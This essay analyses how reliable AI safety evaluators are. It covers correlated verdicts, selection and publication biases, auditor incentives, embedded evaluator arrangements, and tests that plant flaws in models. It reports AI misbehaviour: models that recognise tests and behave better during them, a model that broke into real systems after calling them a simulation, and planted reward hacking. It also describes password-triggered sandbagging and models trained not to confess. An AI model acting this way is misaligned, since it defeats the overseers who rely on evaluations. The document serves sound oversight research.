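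The residual risk is 0.23% after one pass. It falls to 0.025% after four passes, then rises to 0.034% after ten. The rise is much gentler than in the line-up because auditors who raise few false alarms usually agree about sound systems anyway. If they never raised false alarms, the risk wouldn't rise at all.

The limit on how far the risk can fall matters more. If the auditors had been fully independent, four passes would have lowered the risk to 0.00025%, a hundred times less. So once a few auditors agree, checking that they all received the right model may be more useful than another audit.

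Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found a similar effect in a system with two programs, which fails only if both do. They treated the programs' individual failure rates as known, at 1 in 1,000 uses and 1 in 2,000, and the rate at which both failed together as uncertain. Before testing, the middle estimate of that joint rate was 25 in 100,000. It dropped to 5 in 100,000 if the programs failed 10 and 5 times in 10,000 tests but never together.

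If neither program failed at all, the estimate rose to 42 in 100,000. About 15 failures were expected if the programs failed on different inputs. If they failed on the same ones, fewer inputs would cause a failure, so seeing none suggested that their failures overlapped. The result depends on knowing each program's failure rate in advance, which nobody knows for AI evaluators. But it shows why an observer should record each evaluator's findings separately. Flaws that one evaluator missed and another caught are the best evidence that the two don't fail together, and they can also help estimate how many flaws both missed.

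### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators of an AI system may all miss the same failure because the system recognises a test and behaves better during it. Bridges can't do this, and neither can most of the software in the reliability studies.

Suppose that an evaluator would catch 90% of flawed models if they behaved normally, but 20% of flawed models recognise the test and hide the flaw. The evaluator's detection rate drops to 72%, although its methods haven't changed. Without recognition, a second evaluator with the same skill would reduce the misses from 10% to 1%. With recognition, it reduces them only from 28% to 20.8%, and adding more evaluators can't bring them below 20% if those models recognise every test.

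Evidence from 2026 shows that models do respond to such cues, though not always by behaving better. Transluce found slightly more cautious answers when users appeared to work at an AI laboratory, which fits the worry. But Mythos 5 became more dangerous when it treated real targets as part of a simulation. A test that looked like a simulation could therefore have exaggerated the danger, and one that looked like a check on the model's conduct could have hidden it.

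The Mythos 5 incident also showed that a model's account of its situation can mislead an evaluator. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. If several evaluators read the same reasoning, they may all accept the same excuse.

An evaluator can look for this problem by running the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model behaves differently, passes from the more artificial version deserve little weight. If it behaves the same, it may still have recognised both versions as tests, so matching results don't rule the problem out. When evaluators build their test environments separately, the model is less likely to recognise all of them.

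### Capabilities that outgrow the methods

The other shared cause is that models change faster than the methods for examining them. An evaluator may have earned its record by testing chatbots with questions and answers, and then apply the same methods to agents that can run for days and communicate with one another. Salako and Zhao acknowledge a related gap in their companion paper, whose model cannot represent updates that add or remove faults.

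Suppose the evaluator detects 90% of the familiar kinds of flaw but only 20% of the kinds that come with new capabilities. If the new kinds grow from 5% of all flaws to half, its overall detection rate falls from 86.5% to 55%. Its earlier verdicts would show almost no sign of this weakness, because few of the systems had the new kinds of flaw.

Other evaluators' opinions might not reveal the decline either. If all the evaluators developed their methods on the same older models, their detection rates would fall together and they would still agree. Anthropic warned that its standards might fall behind its models, and its later tests of Mythos 5 left out the situation that led to the break-ins.

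An evaluator that does well on one task may not do well on another. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges, each from a different company, averaged 92% accuracy on the 400 pairs from a general test of response quality, but 71% on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The correlation between their errors remained about as high, at 0.60. Some of the drop in accuracy may be because the answers in the safety data are more debatable. Even so, anyone who chose these judges for their accuracy on the first task would have overestimated their accuracy on the second.

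An assessor can limit the problem by splitting the record wherever the systems' capabilities or the evaluator's methods changed substantially, then calculating the effective number of independent verdicts for each part. If only two of the eight model families could act as agents, the evaluator has issued ten verdicts on agents. With a correlation of 0.8 within each family, those ten are equivalent to about 2.4 independent verdicts.

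## Check how evaluators and cases were selected

Correlated verdicts contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Selection can do more harm because it biases a record in one direction, and adding more verdicts selected in the same way does not reduce that bias. An assessor therefore needs to know how verdicts came to be included in the record or left out.

### Lucky evaluators

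Suppose 50 evaluators pass every system regardless of the evidence. Each has passed 20 systems, and each system has a 1% chance of becoming a known failure. The chance that each evaluator has a clean record is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so about 41 of the 50 do. All 41 can truthfully advertise that no system they passed is known to have failed.

If we add ten competent evaluators that detect 90% of flaws, nearly all of them will have clean records too. A customer who picks at random from the evaluators with clean records has a 19% chance of getting a competent one, compared with 17% when picking from all 60.

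Longer records remove most of the lucky evaluators but not all of them. After 299 verdicts without a known failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that an evaluator's rate of known misses is below 1%. But two or three of the 50 rubber stamps would reach 299 by luck, and customers are more likely to hear about those than about the rest. The 95% applies to an evaluator that the assessor picked before seeing its record, not to the one with the best record in a crowded market.

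The assessor should ask how many evaluators were working when the record began, to find out how much of the record luck could explain. The safest correction is to choose an evaluator and then score only its later verdicts. This is slow, because only about 7 of the 41 lucky rubber stamps would have a known miss in their next 20 verdicts.

### Records that ended

Evaluators whose mistakes become public may close or change their names. If the nine unlucky rubber stamps did so, almost every evaluator left would have a clean record, and a newcomer might conclude that evaluators hardly ever miss anything. An assessor can correct this survivorship bias by keeping closed firms on the list and tracing the people who ran them.

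The problem is harder if a failure could kill everyone who might read the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) that such catastrophes bias estimates of risk based on history. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the probability that observers survive it. Among the histories that still have observers at the end, the share that include a catastrophe is

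PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is only 9%. Survivors who judge the risk by how often catastrophes appear in their own past will therefore tend to underestimate it. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, every observer would see a past without one, however high the risk had been.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected the claim of bias. The basic reply is that survivors also know they survived, which is more likely if catastrophes are rare. Suppose 20 systems all had the same chance of killing everyone, either 10% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving all 20 is 12% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower. Being alive afterwards therefore favours the lower risk by about 8 to 1, just as seeing no failures would if failures were harmless to observers.

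The disagreement is about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas nobody alive today existed before the ancient asteroid impacts. That answer is weak for AI evaluators, because the people reading their records were alive before the evaluators gave their first verdict.

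Even if Thomas is right, survival is evidence of low risk and not specifically of competence.

### Shopping for a pass

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can try another if it dislikes the verdict. Suppose three evaluators each detect 80% of flawed systems, their misses are independent, and the developer needs only one pass. The process then stops a flawed system only if all three flag it, which happens 51% of the time (0.8³). If 2% of systems are flawed and each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the chance that a system that passes is flawed rises from 0.4% with one evaluator to about 1% with three.

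The developer may sincerely believe its system is sound and dismiss the first flag as a false alarm, since each evaluator wrongly flags one sound system in 20. Requiring all three evaluators to pass the system would stop 99.2% of flawed systems, but also 14% of sound ones. Whichever rule the developer uses, it should commit to that rule and to the number of evaluators before the first verdict.

Shopping also distorts evaluators' records. Flags that the developer ignored may never become public, and evaluators who seldom raise them get more work, so a long list of clients can be a sign of leniency. To detect shopping, an assessor can ask the developer to name every evaluator it approached, including those whose work ended early. Work can end early even in serious projects. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that any participating company could have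 withdrawn partway through for any reason.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which are evaluators that these recommendations would cover.

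### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state requires certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year to measure emissions.

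The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

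The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. The median gap between an audit and its back-check, as the researchers called these visits, was ten days.
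4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The table compares the two groups using the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

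| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

If each reading above the limit counts as a flaw, auditors detected at most 35% of flaws under the old rules and at most 86% under the new ones. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant's emissions as legal when they were not.

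The false readings clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old rules fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If plants had simply been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have clustered there too. AI assessors can look for similar clustering when a verdict depends on whether a model's score crosses a threshold, but they would also need repeat tests to interpret it.

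Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the difference can't be explained by better firms joining the new scheme. An evaluator's detection rate can therefore change with its incentives. It may be lower when the client controls the next contract than when an assessor measures it under conditions that give the evaluator no reason to please anyone.

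Plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were concentrated at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The researchers tentatively estimated a net benefit of about $6,000 per plant but warned that the estimate depends on strong assumptions.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. The researchers added that the results might weaken over time if, for example, the back-checkers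 began to collude with the auditors.

An AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, and the people who conduct it may care more about the result. Still, similar problems appear in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one credit-rating agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

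In 2002, the United States responded to conflicts of interest in financial auditing by creating an oversight body that decides who can audit public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such a body could punish bad work, but AI companies would still choose their own auditors unless the body also assigned them.

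### Which cases the evaluator gets

Outside evaluators usually see a system after the developer's own staff have tested it. The staff tend to find the easy flaws first, so the flaws left for outside evaluators are fewer and harder to find.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems each have one flaw, and 80 of these flaws are easy to find and 20 are hard. The internal team catches 90% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones, a total of 76. After the developer fixes those, 24 flawed systems remain, 8 with easy flaws and 16 with hard ones. An outside evaluator that catches 90% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones would then find 12 of the 24.

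The internal team's detection rate is 76% and the outsider's is only 50%, although the outsider is as good at finding easy flaws and better at finding hard ones. If the outsider had examined all 1,000 systems first, its rate would have been 78%. The base rate has also dropped from 10% to 2.4%, so a clean record is weaker evidence of the outsider's skill.

To notice this effect, an assessor should ask which tests came first and what they found. Comparing evaluators on flaws of similar difficulty can correct it, as can giving the outsider a random sample of systems from before internal testing.

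Developers can also select the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. An evaluator who checks only the developer's claims may never look for problems the developer didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors define their own measures and criteria.

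Even an evaluator with unrestricted access can read only some of the material. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the team's warning that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If such agents choose which transcripts people read, whatever the agents overlook is missing from the evidence people judge. People can partly correct for this by reading a random sample of what the agents set aside.

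An assessor can also make a selection error by counting cases that the evaluator never judged. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post about METR's early work, quotes METR's explanation that it had piloted informal evaluations with AI companies but did not yet have formal arrangements to evaluate their models. This is a reason not to count METR's silence about a model from that time as a pass.

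### Which verdicts readers get

Suppose an evaluator writes 30 reports that pass a system and 10 that flag one. If developers allow it to publish 90% of the passes but only 30% of the flags, readers will see 27 passes and 3 flags. The evaluator will appear to flag 10% of systems instead of 25%.

The missing flags make the systems look safer, but they can make a good evaluator look worse, because those flags distinguish it from one that approves everything. Anyone who knows the two publication rates can recover the original numbers by dividing 27 by 0.9 and 3 by 0.3, but outsiders rarely know those rates.

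Before starting an evaluation, evaluators could list the system, the question and the report's due date in a public register, so that readers would notice if the report never appeared. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, for much the same reason.

Registration won't solve the problem if the developer controls what a report contains. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could allow for it, but they couldn't tell what the post would have contained if OpenAI's approval hadn't been required.

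METR had more freedom with its Frontier Risk Report. It sent participants a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. Participants could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were left out without a note, so readers had to trust METR's judgment about which omissions mattered.

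Redacting the evidence but publishing the conclusion has a similar effect. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

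That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's competence, which they would want to use the evidence to test. A second evaluator with access to the full version could check whether anything redacted would change the conclusion. This doesn't always happen. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned an Anthropic risk report, METR saw some of the non-public evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

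### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Their first arrangements followed in October and November. The table compares the terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* report Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's come mainly from the companies' announcements, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

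| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
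| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and approved researchers | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, although the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

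Both companies chose their own evaluators, so neither arrangement removes that selection effect. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than the auditors in Gujarat had. It relies on donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, accepts no compensation for its evaluations. But AI companies have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluation. Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally, so an assessor could reasonably ask how much of METR's other work would continue if Anthropic stopped providing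 tokens.

Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which may be a sign of independence. But Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and passing results from it deserve less weight as independent verdicts.

Anthropic's terms give the developer the least control over which cases evaluators see. Its employees can share information with the six METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, so METR can follow up problems that Anthropic didn't choose to show it. The remaining limit is time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and that some material will go unreviewed. Krell's firm sells security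 services, but his point is sound, and METR could address it by stating publicly what it did not examine.

The terms also reduce selective publication. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

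OpenAI keeps more control over the cases. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which is narrower than the survey of misalignment it had proposed. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams.

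Who is interviewed matters because employees may know about failures that don't appear in any report. If 5% of employees know about a problem, an evaluator who interviews 20 employees at random has a 64% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If OpenAI draws up the list of interviewees, the chance could be much lower, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the list can approach the evaluators, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may discourage people with bad news from coming forward.

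Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR article that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason involved sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

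OpenAI answers that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they are testing. That access may be enough to test those claims, but it doesn't help an evaluator discover that OpenAI should have asked about something else.

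Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing. Transluce's terms leave a larger gap, because the public won't see its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

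Neither company's arrangement solves the problem of luck among many evaluators, because that problem depends on how observers compare records. A scheme like Gujarat's could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators from a list of qualified organisations. That list would be short today, and evaluators need time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, which would suit AI laboratories too. If California starts licensing AI auditors, it will have a list to assign them from.

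## Test evaluators on systems with planted flaws

An independent body that assigned evaluators to developers would still need to know which evaluators can find flaws. Evaluators' records seldom include enough flawed systems to show this, and some flaws they miss may never be discovered.

An assessor can instead put flaws into test systems on purpose. With these planted flaws, the assessor knows the right verdict before the evaluator starts. The assessor also knows how many systems are flawed and learns of every miss as soon as the evaluator reports, so there is no need to estimate the base rate or the surfacing probability, which made the 40 quiet passes so hard to interpret.

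### How to run the test

The assessor should settle the whole design before the evaluator sees anything:

1. Choose flaws of the kinds that the evaluator's real verdicts are about, and include a few of each kind instead of many of one kind.
2. Plant them, usually by training a model on examples of the bad behaviour or on documents that describe it.
3. Confirm that each flaw is present, using information the evaluator won't have.
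4. Mix in sound systems, including some that behave oddly but harmlessly. Without them, an evaluator that flags everything gets a perfect score.
5. Hide which systems are flawed, and how many, from the evaluator and from anyone who deals with it.
6. Fix the time, tools and access in advance, at the levels the evaluator has in its real work.
7. Score detections and false alarms separately, and count a detection only if the evaluator names the planted flaw.

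### What 27 out of 30 shows

Suppose an evaluator catches 27 of 30 planted flaws. If every detection rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average afterwards is

(27 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 87.5%.

The detection rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 28 and 4, so there is a 95% chance that it is between 74% and 96%. There is an 89% chance that it is above 80%, but only a 38% chance that it is above 90%. With the same prior, an evaluator would have to find all of 28 planted flaws for us to be 95% confident that its rate is above 90%, one fewer than the 29 needed without a prior.

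Even so, a test on planted flaws gives far more evidence of competence than a record without known failures. An evaluator that detects 90% of flaws is about 33 times as likely to score 27 out of 30 as one that detects 70%. The 40 systems without a known failure gave a ratio of only 1.44, even though they were used for the much easier task of distinguishing a competent evaluator from one that approves everything.

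Suppose the test also included 30 sound systems and the evaluator flagged two of them. The same method gives an average false-alarm rate of 9.4%, with a 95% chance that it lies between 2% and 21%. If 2% of real systems are flawed, only about 16% of this evaluator's flags on real systems would be correct, which readers could not work out if the assessor reported only the 27 detections.

The calculation treats the 30 flaws as independent. If they were three flaws in ten versions each, with a correlation of 0.8 between versions, they would provide less information than four independent flaws.

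### Teams that searched for hidden flaws

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Blinded teams of people then looked for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The result is encouraging, but all the teams searched the same model, so it depends as much on how hard that one flaw was to find as on the teams' competence.

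*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute, which, unlike the earlier exercise, included models without planted flaws. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of the same size had to identify those two and the tasks on which they sandbagged.

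The red team trained the two sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task, which confirmed that it performed below its ability without the password. For one model, Oak, the password was just an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools.

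It was harder to make sure that the other three models were sound. The rules allowed them to score no more than five points below the models they came from. But training had made two of them about ten points worse at a hacking task, so nobody could rule out that they were sandbagging on it. The red team left that task out for those two.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability it gave, after each phase, that a model was sandbagging.

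| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, but padded to look like a larger model | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It had misjudged every model except Oak. Even with Oak, it was more suspicious of a reasoning task, on which Oak was performing normally, than of the hacking task. A score based only on whether the team had flagged Oak would not have reflected these errors.

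Training access changed which models the team judged correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a task was enough to restore its full performance on that task, which is how the team caught Cedar. But the same training sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The team also ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking task. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed Oak and cleared Yew. The researchers knew the answers by then, and they caution that this result is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. An evaluator's detection rate therefore depends on its time as well as its skill, so the assessor should fix a realistic number of hours.

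In each phase, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models. With a uniform prior, one out of two is compatible with a detection rate from 9% to 91%, so Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a rate. The team also wrongly flagged all three sound models in the first phase and two of three in the second. These false alarms are more worrying, although the red team had designed those models to cause them.

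### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Few people are available to take these tests, and they can't repeat one once they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some copies always flattered the user, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. They gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed it more often than the original Llama did.

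The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
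| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means letting the model continue raw text outside its usual role as an assistant, which can reveal things it has learned to hide. This technique helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to use text completion or similar tools by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

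The researchers call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can uncover good evidence in a separate test without helping the investigating agent reach the right answer. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued hypotheses from the summaries instead of their own. In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but misinterpreted it. For example, Petri directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

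An assessor should therefore test the evaluator at work, with its own staff and tools, instead of inferring its competence from how good those tools are. The gap may be smaller for agents stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind today's best models. The researchers expect that more capable agents may need less help.

How the researchers planted a flaw affected the agent's success about as much as which tools it had. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An evaluator's score of 27 out of 30 could reflect flaws planted in an easy way, so a report of the score should describe how they were planted.

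AuditBench measures only part of an evaluator's competence. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is one to find, so the results include no false-alarm rate. A real evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find and can't hedge by making ten guesses, as the agent can. Llama also had quirks that the researchers had not planted and did not remove, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail. Before counting an unexpected report as a false alarm, the assessor should have someone check whether the problem is real.

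### The auditor's briefing can change the result

An automated auditor's findings can also depend on what it reads beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, in which one AI model invents situations for another and a panel of models scores the second model's behaviour from 1 to 10. They tested four auditor-target pairs on coding tasks and usually ran each combination 20 times.

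When they gave the auditor a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs had scored near the minimum from the start. When they instead gave the auditor transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, the scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

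Giving the auditor only the benchmark paper's abstract, without the transcripts, produced most of the increase, perhaps because the abstract suggested ways to tempt a model into cheating. The increase did not recur when the researchers presented the same behaviour differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

The targets were ordinary models without planted flaws, so nobody knows which scores were closest to the truth. A higher score might reflect a real tendency in the target or an unusually strong temptation built by the auditor. Running the same comparison on models with planted flaws, and on sound ones, would help distinguish the two. Until somebody does, an assessor should treat the auditor's instructions and reading material as part of the evaluator. If they change after the test, the 87.5% figure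 no longer clearly applies.

### People miss more when flaws are rare

Planting flaws in half the test systems is efficient, but it may make human evaluators look better than they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

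Kunar and colleagues describe two explanations. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they become less willing to call something ambiguous a target. The effect can be severe for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

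Experts, too, can miss things because they rarely see them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer that a biopsy had confirmed, at the time or later, and 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was an experiment.

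| | In normal work | In the open test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in misses was too large for that. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in normal work, seven were found by all six readers in the open test.

Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because the two settings differed in other ways. People often try harder when they know they are being tested, which would also reduce misses in the open session. The researchers think motivation was, if anything, higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them. Whatever the cause, an assessor who relied on the open test, with its many flawed cases, would have put the detection rate at 88% instead of 70%.

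If an AI evaluator's detection rate fell by the same amount, its residual risk at a 2% base rate would rise from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The actual drop could differ, because a radiologist reads an image in minutes, while an auditor may investigate one model for weeks. The comparison is closest for evaluators who read thousands of transcripts in which almost nothing is wrong.

If each planted flaw requires a whole system, an assessor who wants to plant 30 flaws and keep them to 5% of the workload would need 600 systems. Keeping flaws rare is much easier with transcripts. An assessor could mix 30 that show misconduct into 10,000 ordinary ones, a rate of 0.3%, and count how many the evaluator reports. This would test whether the evaluator can spot misconduct in a transcript, but not whether it can provoke misconduct.

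### Hidden tests at airports

Airports have used planted threats for decades. Many countries require threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must get more training.

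The same approach could work for AI evaluators. A developer and an assessor could commission a seemingly routine evaluation of a system with a planted flaw. They would need to disclose the test before the evaluator published its findings or warned anyone. Evans and colleagues handled a similar problem by telling radiologists about an inserted case only when they tried to file an abnormal report. Evaluators could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when to expect them. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced similar surprise back-checks.

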